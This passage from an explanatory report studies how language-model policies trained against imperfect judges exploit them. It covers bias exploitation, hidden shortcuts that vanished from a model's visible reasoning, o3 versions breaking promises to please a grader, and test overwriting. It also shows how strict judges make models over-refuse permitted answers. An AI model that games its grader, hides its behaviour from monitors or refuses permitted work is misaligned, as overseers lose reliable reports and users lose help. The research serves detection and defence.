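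Incomplete rules remained a problem even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare the model's answers from before and after medical training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

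A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain, while prohibitions and checks of correctness carry only 8.6% of the weight. During training, the share of required content the model supplied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of prohibitions and checks it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't train another model on rubrics with different weights.

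Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining drop is at least partly due to the rubrics, which a better judge can't fix.

The medical company could have the same problem even with a judge that never errs. Suppose the assistant starts sending parents to an online dose calculator with the child's weight already filled in. The judge correctly passes the reply because it contains no dose, but the company would probably want to forbid it. To find out whether the judge or the rule is at fault, the company can have pharmacists check the replies once against the written rule and once for safety. If they find a breach that the judge passed, the judge made an error. If they find no breach but still consider the reply unsafe, the rule needs rewriting.

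### Which biases a policy discovers

A faulty judge has many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one weakness at a time. An ordinary judge scored each answer, and a separate detector added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a blessing for the reader, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. The policy trained on the sum of the two scores. Wang and colleagues said exploitation began at the update when the bonus had made the total clearly diverge from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among the best-scoring answers.

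| Rewarded feature | Start when training on instructions | Start when training on health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Update 116 | Update 91 |
| Blessings | Not exploited | Update 68 |
| Self-praise | Update 478 | Update 460 |
| Fixed layout | Update 301 | Not exploited |

The policy exploited six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features behind the other two were too rare in the policy's answers, and that the policy might have found them in a longer run.

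Among the six runs, the timing seems to depend on whether the feature tends to occur in good answers. For the first 60 updates, before any exploitation, the researchers divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a bad answer did. For the blessings, this ratio was about 1, so training on quality neither favoured nor discouraged them. For self-praise, it was 0.53 to 0.57, meaning that self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training on quality discouraged it at first. The pattern rests on only six runs, but the order stayed the same in tests with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

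Once a policy began exploiting the weakness, the feature usually became at least 40% more common within 100 updates. The fixed layout spread more slowly. When asked to use it, the untrained policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A policy may therefore be slow to exploit a weakness that requires answers that are hard to produce.

Exploitation also made the models worse at their task. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The second measure in this study is a language-model judge with its own biases, so the experiment can detect only exploitation of the added bias.

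The most urgent blind spots for the medical company are therefore those that coincide with helpful replies. Parents may well prefer a dose written in words to a general explanation, so training would favour replies that give one from the start.

### Why random errors do less damage

Training has worked despite a high rate of random errors, though far lower rates have ruined it when the errors followed a pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematical problems. The model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when it was trained without errors.

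Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks using faulty verifiers. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier, but only 0.6% with one that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the trigger was a stock opening phrase instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third error occurred only half the time its trigger appeared, and the model didn't exploit it.

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's error only if it produces replies that cause the error and those replies share a feature that will cause it again. If the medical company's judge passed one in five doses at random, the assistant couldn't learn anything useful from a dose that got through, because the next one would still have an 80% chance of being flagged. But if the judge reliably passes doses written in words, the assistant can keep getting doses through by writing them that way.

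Egashira and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy depended on how often the trigger appeared before training, multiplied by how much more reward an answer earned with the trigger than without it. This may explain why the unreliable trigger had no effect. A policy that solves 85% of problems honestly would lose reward by switching to a trigger that works half the time.

In the earlier example, the medical assistant can reach the judge's error on doses written in words because it already writes doses that way before training. It can trigger the error repeatedly because the judge nearly always misses such doses.

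Chance can decide whether a policy finds a weakness. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned that the judge accepted empty answers. The starting model's training data matters too. Khalifa and colleagues studied programming tasks in which models could cheat by overwriting the tests. Before reinforcement learning, they trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stalled.

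Random errors can still harm training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, although part of this loss may have come from a missing safeguard on the size of the updates. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors determines the kind of damage, while their rate affects the amount. They note that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model and that most tasks were mathematical, so the conclusion is less certain for safety rules.

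### Hidden shortcuts and attention to the grader

In most of these experiments, the judge rewarded something it shouldn't have. A case at Google involved a penalty instead, so it is more similar to the costs used in constrained training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut without writing about it.

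*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

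The 61% refers to the model's vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model.

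The medical assistant that writes doses in words is a similar case, since the policy keeps the behaviour and drops the sign that the judge relies on. The assistant doesn't need any concept of a judge for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever escaped the penalty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models also act on beliefs about their grader.

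Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

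| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also sided increasingly with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. In comparisons without a grader, the influence of the other parties changed little. Højmark and colleagues also found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

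This experiment changed the models' beliefs but didn't train them against a faulty judge, so it doesn't show that they would find a judge's blind spots. It does weaken the assumption that a policy can only discover a blind spot by chance. A model that can reason about its grader might guess that the judge looks for doses in milligrams and try writing them in words instead, even if it rarely did so before.

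### What carries over to a limit

None of these experiments trained a policy to keep a cost below a limit. The four judge studies used only a reward, Google's run had a penalty, and Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour after training. Han's experiments did use limits, but they altered the scores without changing their order, which doesn't create a new blind spot. Lee and colleagues trained against a judge of harmful replies, and their results belong with the methods for checking a judge.

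The basic mechanism should also apply to constrained training, which likewise makes higher-scoring replies more probable and leaves a reply's reward intact when the judge misses a violation.

The amount of exploitation could be quite different for the medical assistant. Wang's smaller policy made no clear progress even with the answer key as its reward, so giving wrong answers that looked right was almost the only way to earn a higher score. The medical assistant can avoid flags more easily by replying cautiously, so it gains from deceiving the judge only if the hidden violation earns more reward than a cautious reply. The pressure to avoid flags also eases once the flag rate is below the limit, whereas a policy trained only on a reward always benefits from a higher score.

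The helpfulness reward has no limit, and the limit on dosing violations doesn't stop the assistant from raising that reward by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, for example by adding material that makes a reply seem complete.

A limit could also change the point at which exploitation begins. In the earlier example with two violations, the blind spot exists from the start, but writing doses in words becomes advantageous only after the multiplier has risen. Pharmacists who checked only the first part of the run could measure a miss rate close to 20% and find no sign of the later shift.

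## How false alarms remove permitted behaviour

A developer who finds that a judge misses violations can make it stricter, but a stricter judge also flags more permitted replies. Training then makes those replies, and similar ones, rarer.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this side effect in 814 training runs. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. In this setup, wrong answers represent violations, and a correct answer that the judge rejects is a false alarm.

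Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

### The price of a stricter judge

The open judges saw each question and answer without the answer key, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers, and Llama learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-off in three steps. At the first step, the judge accepted as many answers as the key marked correct. At the second and third, it accepted roughly 50% and 35% of the untrained model's answers.

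| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Llama's wrong answers to new questions | Llama's "I don't know" to new questions | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49% | 13% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 26% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.94 | 6% | 42% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 56% | 0.4% | 61% | 98% |

Most of these false alarms follow from the cut-off. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts only a share A of all answers, it has to reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the correct ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were correct before training, so even a perfect judge that accepted 35% of all answers would reject 58% of the correct ones. The correct answers the judge rejects are the ones it rates least likely to be correct. At the strictest cut-off, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though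 it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

The same arithmetic applies to the medical company. If 2% of replies break the rule and the judge flags 10%, at least 8% of all replies are false alarms. (Under uniform errors, a policy with no violations at all would then exceed the 2% limit.)

A developer could instead keep the same cut-off and make caution more attractive, much as a higher multiplier does. Yue and Vance tried this by raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. The Qwen model then refused only 5% of the former-state capitals it knew, compared with 82% under the strictest judge. But it answered 33% of new questions wrongly, twice as many as with the answer key, because a larger reward for caution doesn't correct a judge that accepts wrong answers.

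### Twelve answers about former states

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the strictest version of the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12.

Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Llama had known 187 of the former states' capitals before training. Afterwards it replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about those 187, including the one about the Roman Empire, which it had previously answered with "Rome" 32 times out of 32. It refused only 1% of the questions about present-day capitals.

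The model could still name 94% of the capitals it had refused to name when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" during generation.

To find out whether the 12 verdicts had caused the refusals, they built artificial graders that copied a judge's rejections and changed only those verdicts. In a test at the more lenient 0.80 cut-off, Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. There were three runs of each kind, and their results did not overlap. A second test copied the rejections of a strict Mistral judge:

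| Rejected, of the 12 training answers | Capitals Llama refused | Capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four verdicts out of 750 were enough to remove most of the category from Llama. The first row shows that general strictness also removes permitted behaviour, but how much is uncertain because the 31% is an average of two Llama runs that gave 9% and 54%.

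The gap between categories of question was also wider in the trained models than in their judges. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward scheme may explain why. A correct answer about a former state received 0.16 on average, well below the 0.5 for "I don't know", while one about a present-day state received 0.54. A small difference in average reward around 0.5 can therefore determine whether the model still answers a whole category of questions. This can't be the full explanation, because a rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

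### Which errors spread to new questions

Errors about single answers had almost no effect on new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, which shows that the model had memorised the rewarded mistakes. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

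Correct verdicts about single answers also had little effect beyond the questions they were given on. Models trained with the answer key or Claude Sonnet as the grader chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model could by sampling 32 answers and abstaining when the answers disagreed. The graders' knowledge led to only about one more corrected answer per hundred new questions.

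The model gets no verdict on a new question, so its behaviour can depend only on features it can detect in the question or in its own answer. It can detect that a question is about a former state, but no such feature distinguishes an arbitrary set of rejected answers. Yue and Vance tested this by rejecting most correct answers to eight types of question, and 77% to 87% of the effect on the training questions carried over to new ones. When they rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every type, only 4% of the effect carried over.

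The form of an answer also carries over to new questions. In all eight runs, models trained with a grader that also accepted wrong answers if they were long gave longer answers to new questions. As with missed violations, the effect depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can recognise.

If false alarms fall on every kind of question, the model can become reluctant to answer at all. On one dataset, the answer key accepted only a few exact phrasings and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. After training, Llama declined 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs produced a model that said "I don't know" to everything. These four models had also lost knowledge, since they were right 4% of the time when forced to answer, compared with 26% before training.

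### Why overall scores and a five-judge vote missed the loss

At the 0.80 cut-off, Llama scored 81.0 out of 100 overall on new questions, almost the same as the 81.7 at the usual cut-off, and gave a third as many wrong answers. A developer would probably choose this setting. Yet the model had already stopped giving an average of 42% of the former-state capitals it knew, with a range of 10% to 68% across five runs.

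The overall rate of "I don't know" doesn't reveal the problem either. At the same overall rate of abstention, models trained with the strictest judges withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, and models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. Strict judging changed which questions the models declined without increasing the number.

A majority vote of five judges distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the individual judges did, but it didn't help preserve permitted answers. The vote rejected 10 of Llama's 12 former-state answers, and Llama lost 95% of that category. Qwen lost 85%. The judges tended to make the same errors, as in Kohli's study of correlated errors. When one of these judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually did too.

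Yue and Vance got better results with a grader that made no judgement about former states. It rewarded each model for giving the answer that at least 20 of the model's own 32 samples from before training had agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when there was no such answer. On average, this scored within 0.2 points of the answer key, and the models refused only about one in ten of the capitals they knew. The medical company can't replace its judge this way, because its rule concerns what the assistant may say, and agreement among the assistant's replies only indicates what the model believes.

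### How far the result reaches

The main experiments cover short factual questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with two to six runs per setting. A penalty on KL distance also kept the models close to their starting point. The result does extend beyond questions about capitals. After training with strict judges, Llama refused to answer 83% of new questions of the form "In what country is X?" whose answers it had been sure of before training. The figure was 42% after training with comparable random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

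Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in a task closer to safety training. Two untrained models answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the replies. False alarms did not cluster in particular categories, so the task couldn't test the mechanism, and Yue and Vance trained no models on it. It is therefore still unknown whether false alarms about safety rules remove whole topics in this way.

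### Over-refusal in safety training

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that safety training makes models refuse harmless requests, but few of them isolate the judge's errors as the cause. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports the largest change. In one experiment, a small model was trained on harmful prompts and received a reward of 1 whenever the Qwen3Guard classifier classified its output as safe. Its refusal rate on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that rate covers the whole set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

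A model could learn to refuse too often even without false alarms, because refusals are safe and the reward gave no credit for helping. When the developers added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, but the share of replies that a larger model judged safe also fell, from 99.7% to 86.5%. Lee and colleagues also had to look for a reward that preserved helpfulness, although their judge had raised no confident false alarms.

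A model can also learn to refuse permitted questions from correct verdicts on similar forbidden ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces some over-refusal to the harmless wording that appears alongside explicitly harmful words in training prompts. In the models' internal representations, the harmless questions they refused were closer to this wording than the harmless questions they answered.

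*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a study of AI agents, gives more direct evidence that judges favour unnecessary refusals. It describes a judge that compared four replies to a harmless request. The judge gave the refusal 2.0 points, less than an answer based on the available files (2.5) but more than two answers that ignored them, although its instructions told it to prefer helpful replies in borderline cases. This is a single example, and the two answers that scored below the refusal had faults of their own.

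Other evidence suggests that even very frequent false alarms need not make a policy refuse. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words. People classed 221 of the policy's replies as appropriate answers, but the cost model classed only 18 that way. The policy had been trained under this cost model, yet it still answered most of the prompts. One possible reason is that training compares replies to the same prompt, so a cost that is too high for all of them does little to favour refusals.

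False alarms may also do little lasting damage when the policy can avoid them and still complete its task. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered, although training took longer. If the verifier had rejected every answer on a topic, the model would have had no accepted answers to learn from and could not have improved on that topic.

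### General facts about medicines

The medical assistant is allowed to say that a standard paracetamol tablet contains 500 mg, but the sentence looks like a dose. Suppose that such facts make up 2.5% of permitted replies, and that the judge flags 40% of them and no other permitted replies. The overall false-alarm rate is then 40% × 2.5% = 1%, the same as before, even though the judge flags a large share of one useful kind of reply.

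Suppose stating the tablet's strength earns a reward of 1.5, while telling the user to look at the packet earns 1.0. As before, a forbidden dose earns 2.2, the cautious alternative earns 1.0, and the judge catches 80% of forbidden doses.

| Reply | Extra reward over the cautious reply | Average judged cost | Reward per unit of judged cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual dose (forbidden) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
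| Tablet strength (permitted) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |

The policy earns more reward by using its limit on forbidden doses than on permitted facts. At the optimum, the multiplier is 1.5, and stating a tablet's strength scores 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9. Pointing to the packet scores 1.0, so the assistant stops giving tablet strengths.

Once those replies disappear, the false alarms do too, and replies that give doses can make up the whole 2% flag limit. The true violation rate is then 0.02/0.8 = 2.5%, about twice the 1.27% that the uniform formula predicted. If the company had relied on that formula and relaxed the flag limit to 2.58%, the true rate would be 3.2%. The assistant would be less useful and break the rule more often than the company intended.

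A loss of 0.5 on about 2.5% of replies would lower average helpfulness by only 0.0125. If the pattern Yue and Vance found also holds for safety rules, the loss could spread to other general facts with numbers in them, such as how many hours a medicine lasts.

To look for such losses, the company can sort permitted replies by topic before training and count how many the judge flags in each. After training, it can ask new questions on the same topics and compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models, explains how to write safe questions that sound dangerous, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine. The company would also need questions about ordinary quantities, because its judge may react to numbers more than to alarming words.

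The number of answers a judge rejects before training is only a rough guide to what the model will refuse afterwards. With the strictest judges, the share of answers rejected in each category had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the share that Llama later refused. At the more lenient cut-off a developer would probably choose, the correlation was only 0.14, partly because there were too few refusals to rank the categories reliably.

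## Checking a judge before and during training

The error rates that the medical company measures before training don't show which errors the policy will learn to exploit or which permitted answers it will stop giving. The company therefore has to keep checking the judge while the policy changes. Lee and colleagues worked out a procedure for this and tried it on Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities and writes no text. It has four stages:

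1. Before training, fix the judge's question and the confidence at which its verdict counts as certain.
2. Run the judge on replies that people have labelled, to find out in which direction it errs.
3. Train a policy against the judge, while other judges that never affect the reward measure the harm it misses.
4. Have people read replies that the judge confidently passed.

### Before training

Jev estimates the probability p that a reply is harmful, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest level at which Jev's verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled replies. Jev therefore confidently passes a reply if p is below about 0.07 and confidently flags it if p is 0.93 or more. About 19% of the replies in the main test fell in between.

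In the second stage, as described earlier, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies and raised no confident false alarms. A policy trained against Jev therefore has only one kind of confident error to exploit, which is Jev passing harmful replies.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether another judge would catch the harmful replies that Jev confidently missed. They set the cut-offs of two open guard classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, so that each was uncertain as often as Jev. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 29 of the harmful replies and WildGuard missed 33. If Llama-Guard-3's errors had been independent of Jev's, the two would have had about 3 misses in common (30 × 10.9%), but they had 15, and WildGuard and Jev had 16. Raising Jev's confidence level to 0.99 cut its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful replies but left 63% of all replies uncertain, and those would need a second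 judge.

The company should run these tests on replies to its own prompts. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when results from many test sets were pooled, but within a single test set its average probability typically differed from the true rate by about 12.5 percentage points. An error that large would make the average probability useless for enforcing a 2% limit.

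### The share and the amount of missed harm

In the third stage, Lee and colleagues used two measures that are easy to confuse. The gate-pass rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge confidently passes. The passed-harm rate is the share of all replies that are both harmful and confidently passed.

Suppose the medical assistant produces 1,000 replies at the start of training, and 100 of them contain a dose. The table shows two ways the run could end.

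| | Replies with a dose | Doses the judge passes | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2.0% |
| First possible end | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.8% |
| Second possible end | 50 | 45 | 90% | 4.5% |

The gate-pass rate rises in both cases. In the first, training has made both caught and missed doses rarer, but the caught doses have declined faster, which Lee and colleagues call concentration. In the second, the assistant has moved towards doses that the judge misses, which they call escape. Neither the flag rate nor the total number of doses would reveal the escape, because the flag rate falls from 8% to 0.5%, further than in the first case, and the total halves. Only the passed-harm rate distinguishes the two outcomes.

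To calculate either measure, the developer needs to know which replies are harmful. Lee and colleagues used two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, and counted only replies to harmful prompts. They compared the first 50 updates with updates 150 to 299. A run passed if the 95% interval for the change in the passed-harm rate lay entirely below zero and failed if it lay entirely above zero. If the interval included zero, the decision went to the human audit.

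Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on rewards from Jev, without a cost limit. In 11 runs, the reward for a reply to a harmful prompt was 1 − p. According to Qwen3Guard, the passed-harm rate fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in 7. But the gate-pass rate rose in most of them, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have concluded that the policies were escaping the judge.

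### Probabilities against yes-or-no verdicts

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama twice on a yes-or-no version of the same score, with a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This table compares one run of each kind, using Qwen3Guard's labels.

| | Probability: early | Probability: late | Yes-or-no: early | Yes-or-no: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 10.3% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
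| Gate-pass rate | 14.3% | 18.1% | 10.3% | 30.2% |
| Passed-harm rate | 1.48% | 0.54% | 2.00% | 3.74% |

The passed-harm rate rose by 1.7 percentage points in this yes-or-no run and by 1.5 in the other. Both increases were significant, so both runs failed. An ordinary safety benchmark would have missed the problem. The two policies complied with 16% and 17% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 29% before training.

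A likely explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences between replies to the same prompt. Suppose the judge gives eight replies probabilities between 0.01 and 0.06. Under the yes-or-no reward, they all earn 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. Under the probability reward, the reply at 0.01 earns slightly more than the one at 0.06, so training favours it even though the judge passes both. In the Llama runs, all the replies in a group earned the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward.

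This gives the medical company a reason to use the judge's probability as the cost, if that probability is calibrated. But the evidence is limited, because nobody ran the yes-or-no reward on Qwen, and the increase on Llama was significant only for prompts about medicine and mental health, which Lee and colleagues separated out after seeing the results. Under the second reference judge, the change on those prompts was not significant.

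A probability reward doesn't guarantee a good result with every judge either. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, the passed-harm rate showed no significant change as measured by Qwen3Guard. But as measured by gpt-oss-120b, it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the replies behind that increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe, so the researchers would have had no warning of the increase if it had been their only reference judge.

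### What people found among the suspected misses

For the fourth stage, two annotators read 200 replies from the last 50 updates of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 8 of these, or 13.3% (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), had a final human label of "harmful". Reference judges therefore seem to overstate the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

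This makes the level of missed harm less alarming but doesn't show whether missed harm rises or falls during training. If Qwen3Guard always overstates the rate by the same factor, an increase from 2.00% to 3.74% still means real missed harm almost doubled. The audit covered only the end of training, so it can't confirm that the factor stays the same. It also included no replies from the yes-or-no runs, so people have not verified the increase in those runs.

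The two annotators often disagreed (kappa 0.21). At least one of them called a third of the 60 replies harmful, but they never both gave that label to a reply that Jev had confidently passed. When they disagreed, one designated annotator's label was final.

The audit found ten confident misses, including two replies that Qwen3Guard had also passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one, the same one. Even the best judges may miss the same kinds of harmful replies as Jev. But the annotators didn't agree on any of the ten, so most of these replies may instead be borderline and the models' verdicts defensible. Pharmacists should agree more easily on whether a reply states a dose than the annotators did on whether a reply was harmful, so the company's own audit could give a clearer answer.

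Confident misses also limit the gains from delegation, in which a cheap judge decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger model. A confident miss never reaches the stronger model. Among the uncertain replies in the audit, GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful ones but flagged 58% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the harmful ones and flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

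When Lee and colleagues delegated uncertain replies to GPT-4o-mini during training, Llama did not become clearly safer on HarmBench. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it refused 50% and 39% of them in the two runs, compared with 26% and 16% without delegation.

A human audit needs very few replies to detect a large escape. In the earlier example with two kinds of violation, the assistant ends up stating a dose in 20% of replies, and the judge passes nine in ten of these. About 18% of the passed replies then state a dose, so a pharmacist who reads 20 of them at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.82²⁰). If only 1% of the passed replies stated a dose, the pharmacist would have to read 299 for a 95% chance.

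### Permitted answers by topic

The company also has to check whether the model has stopped giving permitted answers. An overall refusal rate depends heavily on the test prompts. With the probability reward, Qwen's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. On the safe prompts of XSTest, another set for detecting unnecessary refusals, they rose only from 8% to 10% and 21%.

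Comparing answers topic by topic, as described earlier, is much more sensitive. If the assistant stops stating tablet strengths, the overall figure changes by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the figure for that topic can change by up to 100 points. If the assistant still answers each of 59 new questions on a topic, the company can be 95% confident that the assistant withholds fewer than 5% of answers on that topic.

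The test should count answers that contain the permitted fact. If an assistant tells the user to look at the packet instead of stating the fact, a refusal classifier might count the reply as help because it contains no explicit refusal.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Reference judges are expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues developed the self-internalization gap, a measure that doesn't need a reference judge. It indicates how far the policy already meets the rubric's criteria without being given them.

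At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer, first with only the user's prompt and then with the rubric as well:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. For example, if the two log-probabilities are −0.6 and −0.4, the gap is −0.2. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it, the gap rises towards 0.

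In four training runs, the gap followed the score from the panel of three frontier models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In every run, the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, even in the two runs with the weak judge, where the panel's score had stopped improving long before.

Mahmoud and colleagues considered two ways a shrinking gap could mislead. The gap would shrink if the answers written with the rubric got worse, but the panel's scores for those answers stayed high throughout. It might also shrink just because answers became longer and more formulaic, but answers lengthened most under the weak judge, and in those runs the gap stopped closing.

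In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping when the training judge's score was highest would have given a panel score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best, so using the gap instead would have helped only modestly. Each setting had only one run.

The company could calculate the gap by adding its rule to the assistant's instructions, but nobody has tested this measure on a prohibition. If the assistant doesn't regard "half of one adult tablet" as a dose, it will write such replies even with the rule in its instructions, and the gap won't flag them. The gap also can't reveal anything the rule leaves out.

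### Searching the training log

A developer can also look for gaming in the training log. For their experiments with added biases, Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing the log. They gave it the prompts, answers, rubrics, total scores and update numbers, but did not tell it which bias they had added.

The agent compares answers from early and late in training and proposes a feature that may be earning extra reward. It then counts how often the feature occurs at several points in training to narrow down when the feature began to spread. Before raising an alarm, it checks that the feature was rare before that point and persisted afterwards.

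It flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the bias. The better of two versions located the start of the exploitation to within 20 updates on average and cost about $0.05 per run. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 points and judged each point separately, missed three of the six runs, all on health questions. A blessing or a stock phrase at the end of a single medical answer looks harmless, and the exploitation is visible only in how the phrase becomes more frequent.

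The test leaves some doubt about whether the agent would work for the company. Wang and colleagues didn't try the agent on the two runs without exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also had the complete log, including the period when the feature was widespread. During a live run, it would have to recognise the start of the pattern without seeing what followed.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes developers regularly auditing an AI agent's logs during training and repairing the training tasks when they found new shortcuts. A grader also gave confirmed cheating zero reward, and the confirmed share stayed below 2% throughout. As with the medical company's flag rate, that figure leaves out any cheating the grader missed.

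### When the judge's version changes

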